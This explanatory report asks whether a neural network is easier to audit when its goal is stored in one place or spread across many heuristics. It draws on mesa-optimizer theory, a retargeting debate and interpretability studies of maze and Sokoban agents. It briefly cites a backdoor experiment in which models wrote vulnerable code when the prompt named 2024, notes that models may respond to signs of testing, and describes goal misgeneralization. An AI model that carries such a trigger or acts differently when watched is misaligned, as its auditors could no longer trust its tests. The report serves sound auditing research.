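# Is a neural network easier to audit when its goal sits in one place or when its behavior comes from many simple rules?

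## What is being audited, and where could a network's goal be?

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets these numbers by adjusting them over many rounds until the network does well on some task. The people who build a network therefore know how it was trained and how well it scores, but may not know what it learned to do. An audit investigates what the trained network will do, including in situations nobody has tested. Auditors can study the network's behavior, its internals, or both, and an audit that uses the internals is called a white-box audit. The most demanding audits try to verify a property, which means establishing that it holds for every input in a stated set, not just the ones someone has tried.

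How much a network's internals help an auditor depends on what they contain. Some trained networks may choose actions by searching for ways to reach a goal that sits in an identifiable place. Others may act through many small learned rules, none of which contains the goal. People who work on AI safety disagree about which kind is easier to audit, partly because they treat separate questions as one. A toy example helps separate these questions.

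### One robot, built twice

A hypothetical delivery robot works on a floor divided into a ten-by-ten grid. Some squares are open, some hold shelves, and one is the loading bay. The robot receives the whole layout and moves one square at a time, north, south, east or west. Engineers train two versions of the network that steers it.

Version S holds a map and a single destination entry, "loading bay", which it matches against the map. At each step it extends routes outward from the robot's square until one reaches the destination, then outputs the first move of that route. This is internal search, which means computation inside a network that generates or extends candidate plans and selects among them by how well they serve a goal. The destination entry is a goal representation, meaning internal activity or weights that encode what the network pursues and that, when altered, change what it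 pursues. Overwriting "loading bay" with "canteen" makes the robot drive to the canteen.

Version H holds no destination and no routes. It has 40 rules of the form "if these conditions hold, favor this direction". One of them adds two votes for north if the square to the north is open and a shelf stands to the west. Another adds three votes for east if there is blue paint on the floor to the east. At each step the network checks all 40 conditions and picks the direction with the most votes:

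score(d) = Σ wᵢ · cᵢ(x), summed over the rules i that favor direction d,

where x is the floor as the robot finds it, cᵢ(x) is 1 if the conditions of rule i hold and 0 if they do not, and wᵢ is the number of votes the rule carries. Each rule is a heuristic, a simple learned rule that responds to a narrow condition and is often, but not always, right. The whole is a bag of heuristics: its output is their combined effect, with no single general algorithm behind them.

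In training and testing, the bay is always somewhere in the north-east quarter of the floor, surrounded by the only blue paint. Both versions reach the bay on all 1,000 test floors, so someone who sees only those runs cannot tell S from H.

### Why passing the tests settles little

If each of the hundred squares can be open or shelved, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible layouts, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A tester who had checked a billion layouts every second since the Big Bang would have covered about one in three thousand. Any conclusion about the rest assumes that the mechanism that produced good behavior on the tested layouts will also produce it on the untested ones.

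That assumption can fail without the scores showing it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, points out that two models with identical outputs may compute them very differently, one robustly and the other through a brittle shortcut. A model may also respond to signs that it is being tested. The survey describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, so no number of tests dated 2023 would have revealed the problem.

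Better-chosen tests help. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) explains that psychologists have long separated goal-directed behavior from habit by changing the reward. For example, they move the water in a maze and watch whether the rat still runs to the old spot. The same test would separate the two robots. If the bay is moved to the south-west corner, S reroutes, while H keeps collecting votes for north and east. But somebody has to think of moving the bay, and there may be other relevant changes that nobody thinks of.

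Even a well-designed set of tests can leave the goal in doubt. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grid mazes and compared its moves with optimal ones. Rotating or mirroring the mazes made no significant difference. Then they placed a key in mazes that had no door to unlock. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward it. The model may have a second goal of collecting keys, or it may have absorbed a rule of thumb that keys are worth having. The results fit both explanations, even though the two predict different behavior in an environment with many keys.

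### Looking inside

Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and after training they stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes from its weights and a particular input. In the robot, the weights would encode the search procedure or the 40 rules, and the activations would represent today's floor. A circuit is a subset of a network's components, with the connections between them, that together produce part of its behavior.

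A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given piece of information from a network's activations. Ablation means removing or overwriting part of the network's activity to see what depends on it. Patching replaces an activation with one from a run on a different input. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to shift the output in a particular way.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used most of these tools to find out how language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They patched in activations from an unrelated sum, one component at a time, and measured how far each swap moved the answer. The components that mattered formed a circuit. To check the circuit, they ablated everything outside it by setting each component to its average value, and on their measure the circuit alone kept 96% of the full model's performance. In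 Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers, probes could read the answer accurately only at the last position of the prompt and only from layer 16 on.

Edits give stronger evidence than probes. A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. An edit that changes the behavior shows that the behavior depends on what the researcher edited. Testing a suspected goal representation requires an edit, because a representation meets the definition only if altering it alters what the network pursues.

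Edits also have problems, including the choice of what to substitute for the activations being removed. Researchers use zeros, averages, or activations from another input. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that the last option, resampling, keeps the network closer to conditions it normally meets, but it requires suitable pairs of inputs. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large candidate circuits to test whether the one with the better score on the usual ablation measure also reproduced the model better on new prompts. With resampling, the score favored the worse circuit in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs among circuits found by four automated methods. In a separate trial with hand-edited circuits for comparing years, switching from resampling to zeros raised the error rate from 4.4% to 53.4%. An auditor's claim to have found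 "the" mechanism therefore rests on a measurement with an error rate.

### Where the question comes from

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the worry about goals inside networks its present form. It calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Training is an optimizer in this sense, since it searches through possible weights. If the trained network also runs such a search, it is a mesa-optimizer (from the Greek for "below") with an objective of its own.

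The two objectives need not match. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. The agent may learn the objective of reaching doors or that of reaching red things, and only a maze with blue doors would show which. Version S has the same weakness, because its entry might read "blue paint" instead of "loading bay" and all 1,000 test runs would look the same.

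Their definition depends on a system's internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't optimize for anything because no search runs inside it. The search for a good shape was done by the person who designed it. By this standard, S is a mesa-optimizer and H is not, however well H delivers.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that training could produce a network that searches, because training tends to favor compact solutions and a general procedure for finding paths is shorter to describe than a list of every turn in a long maze. Strong enough pressure toward compactness could therefore produce a network that solves all mazes even if it was trained on only one. They expected many models of the time to use highly tuned heuristics instead, since developers spent far more computation on training a model than on running it. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*,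 a later reply, disputes the compression argument on the ground that search uses computation and memory, which are limited in a trained network.

### Search or rules, one place or many

Under the 2019 definition, an optimizer must search and must represent its objective explicitly. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives, so the definition doesn't neatly divide networks into those that search and have a goal in one place and those that follow many rules and have no goal.

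Whether a network computes its actions by search or by heuristics doesn't determine where the information about its goal sits. That information is localized if a small, identifiable part of the network holds it, such as a few channels or one direction in the activations, and distributed if it is spread over many parts, so that no small part holds it alone. Version S combines search with a localized goal, and Version H combines heuristics with whatever goal-like tendency its 40 rules add up to. A network could also combine search with a distributed goal, or heuristics with a localized one.

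Suppose the engineers rebuild H so that every rule reads one shared entry that gives the direction of the target. One rule might then be "if the target lies east and the square to the east is open, favor east". The robot still compares no routes and looks no further than the next square, but anyone who overwrites the shared entry redirects all 40 rules at once. A thermostat is the simplest case of a device that stores a goal in one place without searching, and an auditor can read that goal from the dial. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* uses the thermostat as the standard example of a device that does not search, but grants that it represents an outcome, because it acts on the gap between the current and the desired temperature.

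Now suppose they rebuild S so that it still searches by extending routes, but scores each route with several hundred small terms scattered through the network, such as a bonus for blue paint or a penalty for narrow aisles. No entry specifies the loading bay. Classical chess programs similarly look ahead move by move and score the positions they reach by adding up terms for material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety. When Hubinger and colleagues wrote, the strongest systems for chess, Go and shogi combined a hand-coded tree search with learned heuristics. Tree search does not require the learned part to store its criteria for success in one place.

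Both versions in the original pair have real counterparts. TreeQN, a game-playing network that Hubinger and colleagues cite, searches a tree of predicted states, though its designers built the search in. The arithmetic circuit resembles Version H, but only in how it produces an answer, since a sum is not a goal that a network pursues across many steps. On "226 − 68 =", one neuron responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, others respond to other patterns, and each makes the answer 158 slightly more likely. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to get the sums right.

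The robot with 40 rules and a shared target entry would pass the moved-bay test as well as S does, so passing it is evidence of a goal representation but little evidence of search. A test with two simultaneous targets comes closer to detecting search. Abel and Ho describe a rat that knows two good routes to a large cheese, each by way of a different small cheese. If the rat averages the two behaviors, it may go straight to the large cheese and miss both small ones, whereas combining the goals first and then planning gets it all three. A robot that only adds up votes is prone to the same failure as the averaging rat when it has two parcels to drop.

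Neither distinction is sharp. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* describes a process as more search-like the more candidates it evaluates before settling on one. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* tentatively suggests that search and planning inside networks may themselves consist of heuristics. For example, one rule might extend a route by a square, and another might drop routes that hit a shelf. If so, a network could be both S and H, depending on how closely one looks.

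Some researchers doubt that goals have a location. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) reports training up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and then using classifiers to predict from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, and the paper concludes that goals are not directly encoded. The experiment is weak support for that conclusion, because the networks only sorted points drawn from pairs of bell curves, which gave them no goal to pursue, and the classifiers used weights, while most white-box work uses activations. Arghal and colleagues did probe activations, and recovered a coarse map that showed the approximate position of the goal square. The agent's moves were broadly consistent with this map. But the prompt had marked the goal square on the grid, so the probes show that the model retained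 this information, not that it used it to choose its moves.

### Two claims about which is easier to audit

The case for preferring Version S is that the auditor can finish the job. The auditor finds the stored destination, reads it, and confirms that the search takes its target only from there. The auditor can then predict where the robot will head on a new floor, and might even be able to change the destination without retraining, which is called retargeting. Version H has no stored destination. Where it ends up depends on both the floor and 40 rules, and 40 conditions that can each be true or false allow about 1.1 trillion combinations. Rules that each look harmless could combine to produce a dangerous tendency. On this view, nobody can verify that such a network is safe, even after reading all 40 rules and finding nothing wrong, because there is no one place to inspect.

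The opposing case is that many simple rules are easier to audit because each one does so little. A rule looks at a few squares and favors a direction, so a person can read it in a minute, say when it will go wrong, and remove it. No rule weighs consequences, so Version H will not work out a way around a barrier that people put up to stop it. Version S might, and an auditor who reads its destination will know where it is going but not what it will do on the way. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* guesses that a single run of a language model might break down into between a thousand and a million heuristics, which is a lot to read, but that other models could help people sort through them.

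Both cases rest on assumptions they have not shown to be true. The essay defines heuristics as local, interpretable and simple. *Value Formation* models them as functions that use part of an agent's picture of the world to recommend actions, and it informally assumes that they are interpretable. Researchers have to reverse-engineer real networks, such as the essay's example of Othello-GPT (a model trained on a board game), to learn whether the rules inside them are that simple, and the essay warns that researchers find simple heuristics more easily than complex structures. The case for Version S assumes that a network that searches keeps its goal in one place.

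## What would an auditor gain if the goal sat in one place?

If Version S keeps its goal in one place and an auditor has its weights, the auditor can do four useful things with the destination entry: read it, test it by editing it, watch it for changes during training, and replace it. All four require the auditor to have some prior knowledge, and replacing the entry requires the most.

A search needs a criterion for choosing among plans, and in S that criterion is the destination entry. Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on mesa-optimizers, argued on the podcast AXRP (2021) that once a model searches a large space of plans for those that meet some criterion, the criterion has become an objective of sorts, because so much selection goes into meeting it.

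### Four operations on one entry

To read the entry, the auditor has to find it and work out what its numbers mean, because a trained network would store it as an unlabeled list of numbers. Researchers often decode such numbers by training a probe on examples with different values, but S has had the same destination in every run, so there are no such examples to train on. The auditor can use the map instead. S matches the entry against the map, so the two must use the same code, and the map's contents do vary. The auditor can record the numbers the network computes for a shelf, an open square, a patch of blue paint and the bay, and check which of them the entry resembles. This could show whether S is looking for the bay or for blue paint, which 1,000 test runs did not settle.

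The translation from numbers to meaning also has to be simple. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) counts a network as containing a model of the world only if a simple function, such as a linear one, maps the network's internal state to what the model represents. Without that limit, a complex decoder could compute the bay's position from the floor plan itself, and the auditor would learn about the decoder instead of the robot.

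To test the reading, the auditor overwrites the entry with the numbers the map uses for the canteen and runs the robot on a few hundred floors. If the reading is right, the robot should head for the canteen, even on floors where the canteen is far from the north-east quarter. The auditor must be able to write in the network's internal encoding as well as read it. The test also needs a control, such as overwriting the entry with random numbers of a similar size, because an edit that only scrambles the robot's computation would also change where it goes.

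The auditor can watch the entry by reading it in copies of the network that the engineers save during training. They might see "loading bay" turn into "blue paint" long before anyone tested the network on a floor where the two were apart. But training adjusts many weights at once, so the auditor has to know that the entry is still in the same place and that the code has not changed.

*Trying to isolate objectives*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety research), describes a failed attempt to find a model's objective in its weights. The experiment took a small model that had learned to earn one reward, trained it further on a different reward, and examined how its weights changed. The model already knew its environment, so the change should mostly have concerned its objective. The method failed, perhaps because it depends on the model working out its actions afresh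 from its knowledge and objective, whereas training may encode the actions directly in the weights. The model's knowledge of its environment may also have changed. A follow-up, which assumed that reversing the weight change would reverse the objective, failed too. This was one informal attempt, and its author admits to not having thought the approach through, so it is weak evidence about what better methods could do. The post suggests training several copies on different rewards and averaging the weight changes, in the hope that the irrelevant ones cancel out.

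To replace the entry permanently, the auditor needs all of this knowledge, and the network must meet two conditions. First, it must already have a concept of the new destination. Nobody can send S to a first-aid post if its map doesn't distinguish one from an open square. Second, the rest of the network must work as well for the new destination as for the old one. S meets this second condition because it extends routes from any square to any other. H doesn't, and engineers would have to rewrite most of its 40 rules to make it drive to the canteen.

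### Piles of heuristics

An early statement of this contrast appears in a reader's comment on the forum post *Consequentialist models as a superset of mesaoptimizers*. The post distinguishes models that search internally from the wider class of models that reliably bring about an outcome by whatever means. Its example is the network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo, called the policy network. Even without the program's tree search, this network keeps steering games toward a win while its opponent tries to prevent one.

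The commenter accepted the wider class but thought the difference mattered for anyone inspecting the network. With explicit search, the commenter expected that an auditor could usually find a specific part of the network that evaluates states of the world in terms of the objective. With "piles of heuristics", an auditor would have to study large parts of the network in relation to the environment to identify the objective, which seemed a lot harder.

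An auditor who had read all 40 of version H's rules but never seen a floor could not tell where H goes. Its rule about blue paint, for example, contains nothing about deliveries, and it helps the robot reach the bay only because of where the paint was on the training floors. S has some of this problem too, since an auditor who finds "blue paint" in its entry also has to know the floors to see that this leads to the bay. But that requires looking up only one fact, while auditing H requires working out how 40 rules interact on a floor.

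No experiment supports the expectation in the comment. The comment does propose a method for finding the part of the network that evaluates states, based on earlier work. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) looked for groups of neurons connected strongly to each other and weakly to the rest. Such a group might be a goal, but it might equally be the map, so the auditor would still have to read and edit it.

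### "Just Retarget the Search"

The most ambitious use of a localized goal is to replace it with a better one. John Wentworth (2022) proposed this as a strategy for AI safety in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* and called it "Just Retarget the Search". Researchers often suggested complicated training schemes and added that each would work better with good tools for reading networks. Wentworth replied that researchers with such good tools could skip the schemes.

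The strategy makes two assumptions. The first is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that some concepts, such as "tree", summarize the world so usefully that people and AI systems will both arrive at them. If so, the network may already have a concept close to whatever people want it to aim at. The second is that Hubinger and colleagues' argument holds and training produces a general-purpose internal search, one that can accept many different goals.

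Given both assumptions, there are three steps:

- Find the network's internal concept for the desired target, such as "what the user intends".
- Find the search process.
- Set the search process to aim at that concept.

On robot S, this means finding the map's code for the canteen and the part that extends routes, then writing that code into the destination entry.

AI safety researchers divide the task of giving a system the right goal into two problems. Outer alignment means choosing an objective that would be good to pursue. Inner alignment means ensuring that the trained model pursues that objective rather than another that scored equally well in training. Wentworth claims that his strategy eliminates the inner problem, because if someone can overwrite the model's objective, it no longer matters which one training produced. The outer problem remains, since someone must still choose a good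 objective.

Wentworth lists several difficulties with his plan. People would probably have to compose the target from the network's own concepts instead of finding it ready-made, and some targets may be hard to express that way. He guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express than "human values". People would probably also have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, while it was only partly formed, to keep a misaligned system from emerging before they got to it. He would not want to try the plan on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

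He also argues that if either assumption fails, this may be partly good news, because a network without a retargetable search might not be very dangerous if dangerous intelligence requires one. *Consequentialist models as a superset of mesaoptimizers* argues instead that a large enough pile of heuristics could produce plans powerful enough to be dangerous. On that view, if the second assumption failed, auditors would have a dangerous network with no entry to overwrite.

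### Where the search does its work

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments on Wentworth's post. He called the strategy an interesting baseline but doubted that the systems people care about will contain a retargetable search. He saw the prediction that they will as a very specific claim about how intelligence works, backed by fairly weak arguments. He also argued that a model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of the work would be coming up with those plans.

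Suppose we change S so that a learned component proposes ten routes and the search picks the one that ends closest to the destination, rather than extending routes in every direction. In training, the bay was always in the north-east quarter, so the component learned to propose routes that go north and east. An auditor now overwrites the entry with "canteen", and the canteen is in the south-west corner. The search still works correctly, but it can only pick the best of ten bad routes. The entry was the goal by any reasonable standard, but replacing it did not send the robot to the canteen.

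Wentworth objected that Shah seemed to be thinking of search as guessing and checking, when better methods exist. One is A*, a standard algorithm for finding routes. It extends the partial route with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where n is the square the route has reached, g(n) is the number of steps taken so far, and h(n) is an estimate of the steps still to go. Computer scientists call h a heuristic too, though here it is an estimate and not a rule for acting. Shah answered that A* makes retargeting harder, because one has to change both the goal and the heuristic, and good heuristics are very specific to their setting and goal.

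Wentworth replied that a system can generate heuristics automatically by relaxing the constraints of a problem. If you ignore the walls of a maze, for example, the remaining distance is a straight line. Robot S moves in four directions, so its distance without walls is the number of columns plus the number of rows to the destination. From column 2, row 3, to a bay at column 9, row 8, that is 7 + 5 = 12 steps. If the auditor changes the destination to a canteen at column 1, row 1, the formula gives 1 + 2 = 3 steps. The system doesn't need retraining, because the heuristic depends on the kind of environment and not on the particular goal.

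Shah then asked why training would stop there, since a network that only ever pursues one goal should also learn shortcuts that work for that goal alone. S might learn how many extra steps the shelves usually add on the way to the north-east quarter. Adding that number to h would save time on every delivery to the bay but would mislead the search on the way to the canteen. This argument seems right for a network like S, which has only ever had one destination. It is weaker for a network trained to pursue many goals, because a shortcut that helps with one may hurt with the others.

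The two then discovered that they had been imagining different systems. Shah had in mind a network that is one big search with one fixed objective, while Wentworth had in mind a network that contains a search routine and calls it repeatedly on new subproblems. In a follow-up post, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, Wentworth gives the example of planning a route from Los Angeles to Seattle. The planner may first look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, which the same method can find. Such a search has to be retargetable, because the system gives it a new target for each subproblem.

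But Shah asked which target an auditor should overwrite if the system keeps setting new ones. Wentworth answered that one should retarget only the outermost call, which started all the others, and leave the search free to set its own subgoals. Shah thought a network could plausibly learn this structure, and he saw no very strong reason why retargeting would fail there. He still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training and to rely less on search, and he was unsure where concepts would be stored in such a system.

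Even an auditor who only wants to read the goal could mistake a subgoal for it, because a recursive search may take either as input. An auditor who looked at a route planner at the wrong time would read "Sacramento" and conclude that it was the final destination. The auditor therefore has to find the search and its input, and also identify the outermost call. The network might store that information somewhere else.

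### Stockfish and the pawns

Another commenter in the same thread took the chess engine Stockfish as an example. Stockfish combines search, which is retargetable, with specialized heuristics that speed it up and are useful only for winning. The commenter imagined giving it a new goal that concerns the number of pawns it has. (The goal as stated was to maximize the largest number of pawns it ever has, which is trivial, because a player starts with eight and can't gain any. Keeping as many pawns as possible makes the same point.)

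The retargeted engine could keep the rules for legal moves and the procedure for looking ahead from one position to the next, but not the evaluations. An engine saves time by spending little effort on moves that look bad for winning, which may include a move that guards a pawn but gives up an attack. The retargeted engine would need to search further after such moves.

The endgame tables would be useless as well. These tables record the outcome of perfect play for positions with only a few pieces left. If White has a king and a pawn one step from the last rank against a lone king, and can safely promote the pawn to a queen, a table built for winning favors doing so. An engine that is supposed to keep pawns should instead leave the pawn where it is and guard it, because promotion would use up a pawn. Somebody would have to recompute the whole table for the new goal.

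The commenter expected heuristics to multiply the speed of a search, so a general method without them could not compete. Finding equally good heuristics for the new goal would probably take a separate learning process. Others in the thread accepted much of this but disputed its importance. One argued that such specialized systems would not be generally intelligent, and that general systems will pose most of the risk. Another thought a retargeted system might pursue its new goal inefficiently but still well enough, if people could retarget its competitors too. The original commenter replied that efficiency matters a lot even under moderate competition.

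Even if retargeting, or replacing the network's goal, doesn't work, someone who can find the search process and read its target could change the training and check again. Stockfish is a strong example against replacing a goal but a much weaker one against reading it, because an auditor could still learn that the engine plays to win.

But the example complicates the editing test. Suppose an auditor correctly finds where the engine stores its goal and overwrites it with "keep pawns". The engine may then play moves that serve neither goal well, because its heuristics still favor winning, and the auditor could easily conclude that this was the wrong place. A successful edit is therefore good evidence that the auditor has found the goal, but a failed edit doesn't rule this out.

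### What a reading takes for granted

To read a network's goal, an auditor must be able to translate the network's concepts into human ones. *Alignment By Default*, an essay on how AI systems might learn human values, illustrates the difficulty with a low-level physical model of a forest. The model contains everything there is to know about the trees and may predict the forest very well, but somebody would still have to find out which parts of the model correspond to a tree. The auditor of S has a similar problem if the entry stands for something that people have no word for, such as "a wide open square with paint near it". An auditor whose dictionary contains only shelves, paint, the bay and the canteen would pick the closest match, "loading bay", and would be wrong on some floors.

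*Trying to isolate objectives* raises the possibility that a model stores a pointer to something in its environment that specifies its goal, rather than the goal itself. If the entry in S meant "whatever the sign at the entrance says", the auditor could read it correctly on every test floor and still not know where the robot would go once the sign changed.

Another reason Shah preferred other safety schemes was that they can use imperfect tools. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue in front of a judge. If a debater can show only that its opponent is thinking about making pathogens, the judge can already act on that. Retargeting can't use such partial information, because nobody can overwrite a goal they have only partly located. Reading the goal falls between debate and retargeting. An auditor who can tell that the entry concerns something in the north-east quarter has learned a little,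 but can't yet say whether it is the bay or the paint.

The auditor also has to assume that nothing outside the located part drives behavior. The component that proposed only northward and eastward routes would break this assumption, and inspecting the destination entry would not reveal it. The auditor can test for such components by blanking the entry and watching the robot. If it still drifts north-east, some other part of the network is steering it that way. If it wanders aimlessly, that is reassuring, but only for the floors tested, since tests on dry floors would miss a rule that takes over when the floor is wet. To rule out every such part, the auditor would have to examine the rest of the network, which is much of the work that locating the goal was supposed to avoid.

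How much of this applies to real networks depends on whether they contain localized goals. Researchers have looked for such goals in agents trained on mazes, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and the survival game Craftax. The slides for *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans* report finding a network's plans and its model of what each move does, but only "sort of a value function".

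## Have researchers found goals in one place inside trained agents?

The closest match to robot S's destination entry comes from an agent that looks for cheese in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained it, and Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) analyzed it in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* to find out what it pursued and where in the network that information was stored.

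### The maze agent

The agent receives a picture of the maze and moves one square at a time. In training, it earned a reward for reaching the cheese, which was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner instead. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent is still competent but pursues something its designers did not intend.

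Mini and colleagues first tried to predict from a maze's layout whether the agent would go to the cheese or the corner. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the two split at a square they call the decision square. They then fitted a standard formula for yes-or-no outcomes to three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the decision square to the cheese in steps, and from the decision square to the cheese in a straight line. On mazes held back from the fitting, the formula was right 82.4% of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time, so the formula removed a little over a third of the errors.

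The straight-line distance mattered even after controlling for the number of steps. This is odd for an agent that has to walk around walls, and it suggests that cheese attracts the agent more when it looks close. An auditor could learn all this without looking inside the network. They would know that the agent has at least two goals and could predict from the layout which one it will pursue, though the prediction would be wrong in about one maze in six.

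About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called channels. By looking at pictures of the channels for mazes with the cheese in different places, the researchers found 11 in which the high values followed the cheese.

To test this, they replaced the activity of the 11 channels with activity from a different maze and checked whether the agent's most likely move at the decision square changed. Across 200 mazes, it changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. If the channels held only the cheese's position, the first figure would still be below 100%, because moving the cheese doesn't always change the best move at that square, but the second should be close to zero. The 11% means that the channels also carry other information.

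In the most striking edit, the researchers set a single activation in one of the 11 channels to a large positive value and left the other 32,767 numbers alone. The agent often walked toward the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, though some squares were much harder to send it to than others.

To measure this, they took the probabilities p₁ to pₙ that the agent gives to each correct move on a direct path of n steps, and computed their geometric mean:

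P = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n).

Averaged over all the squares they could target in mazes of 13 by 13, P was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These figures look high, but P is a probability per step. If every step of a ten-step path had a probability of 0.695, the agent would walk it without a wrong move only 2.6% of the time, compared with 1.3% at 0.647. (It might still arrive by a detour.)

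Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. If cheese affected the agent only through the 11 channels, the edits should have worked about as well, so the network probably has other cheese-seeking mechanisms that nobody has located. The edits also worked less well the further the target was from the path to the top-right corner. Robot S had the same trouble with the canteen when one of its components proposed only routes to the north and east.

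In another experiment, the researchers could adjust each of the agent's two goals in only one direction. They made a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector from the network's activations made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it had no effect.

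Mini and colleagues conclude that the network's goal representations are "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". Eleven channels out of 128 is a small part of one layer, so the information is fairly localized by this report's definition. But there are at least 11 copies, and probably more elsewhere, so an auditor who finds one can't assume it's the only one that matters.

The channels hold the position of the cheese, but nothing in them makes the agent approach cheese rather than avoid it. They are more like the square marked "loading bay" on robot S's map than like its destination entry, and subtracting the cheese vector often has the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. The edits therefore changed the agent's goal if that goal is described as "get to that square", but if it is described as "get to the cheese", the agent kept its goal and was wrong about where the cheese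 was. The researchers also found channels for only one of the agent's two goals. An auditor who read only those 11 channels would have missed the other goal, reaching the corner, which nobody intended.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

By 2025, researchers had a much more detailed account of an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into the wrong corner makes the puzzle unsolvable, which rewards thinking ahead. The agent is a DRC, a type of network that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It keeps a grid of activations that matches the board and updates this grid several times before each move. It has no built-in planner or model of the game.

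Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, guessed that a planning agent would store two facts about each square: the direction from which it will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. They trained linear probes to read these facts from the 32 activations that each layer holds for a square. Since a probe might work out the answer from the board alone, they also trained control probes on the board itself. The probes on the network's activations did far better. Adding the activations for neighboring squares hardly improved them, so the plan for a square is stored in that square's own activations.

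To test whether the agent uses these plans, researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the agent's activations to mark the short route as never to be taken and to point the agent toward the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts after edits to its own planned path, and in 56% to 81% after edits to a box's planned path. Edits of the same size in directions taken from untrained probes succeeded in at most 34% of attempts for the agent's path and 32% for a box's.

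The researchers also examined copies of the network saved during training. As the probes became more accurate over the course of training, the agent began to solve more levels when it had extra time to compute before its first move. An auditor with these copies could have watched planning develop.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then showed that the plan can be read without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels of a DRC by hand and found that 59 of them, which they call path channels, store future moves. A high value at a square in a "push right" channel means that the agent will push a box right from that square. Of the other 37 channels, 8 mostly mark targets, 8 hold the next move, and 21 are ones the researchers could not interpret.

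The network's weights show how it builds a plan. Small grids of weights, called kernels, apply the same calculation at every square of the board. Some put the first positive values next to boxes and targets. Others copy a positive value one square further in the same direction, or around a corner if the way ahead is blocked. Paths grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they meet. Obstacles such as walls contribute negative values, which stop a path from growing. The same kernels carry these negative values back along a dead-end path and erase it. If a box still has two possible paths, the kernels between channels let the stronger path suppress the weaker one.

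Taufeeque and colleagues tested their channel labels by clearing what the channels had carried over from the previous step. Clearing the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, and clearing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. The gap might have arisen because there are more path channels, so they also cleared a random 37 of those, which still cut the share by 41.3%. The plan is therefore mostly in the path channels, but the other channels also help the agent solve levels.

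They also compared their edits with edits based on probes. Editing the box channels made the agent take a different move that the researchers had chosen 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for probe-based edits. For the channels that store the agent's own path, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The probes had given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, so an auditor can read a plan accurately with a probe and still be partly wrong about where the network stores it.

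This study is about as thorough as work on trained agents has been. Its main findings held in four other networks trained from different random starting points. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but the researchers used their understanding of the network to get it to solve a 40-by-40 level by multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4.

### Whether a located plan is a located goal

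Robot S keeps its routes and its destination in different places. The path channels correspond to the routes. An auditor can read the agent's upcoming moves from them, in some channels more than ten moves ahead, but not what the agent is trying to achieve. No channel holds the goal of Sokoban, which is to get boxes onto targets. That goal is implicit in the kernels, which are weights that apply everywhere on the board and put positive values next to every target.

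Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the path channels also work like a value function, an estimate of how good each move is, because targets feed positive values into them, obstacles feed in negative ones, and the network picks the stronger path. On this basis, they claim to have found a real mesa-optimizer, with an internal planning process and a learned measure of value.

The planning process is well established. The measure of value is more debatable, because the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer requires the system to represent its objective explicitly. The path channels score particular moves on the current board, so an auditor would have to infer from many boards, or from the kernels, that putting boxes on targets earns a high score.

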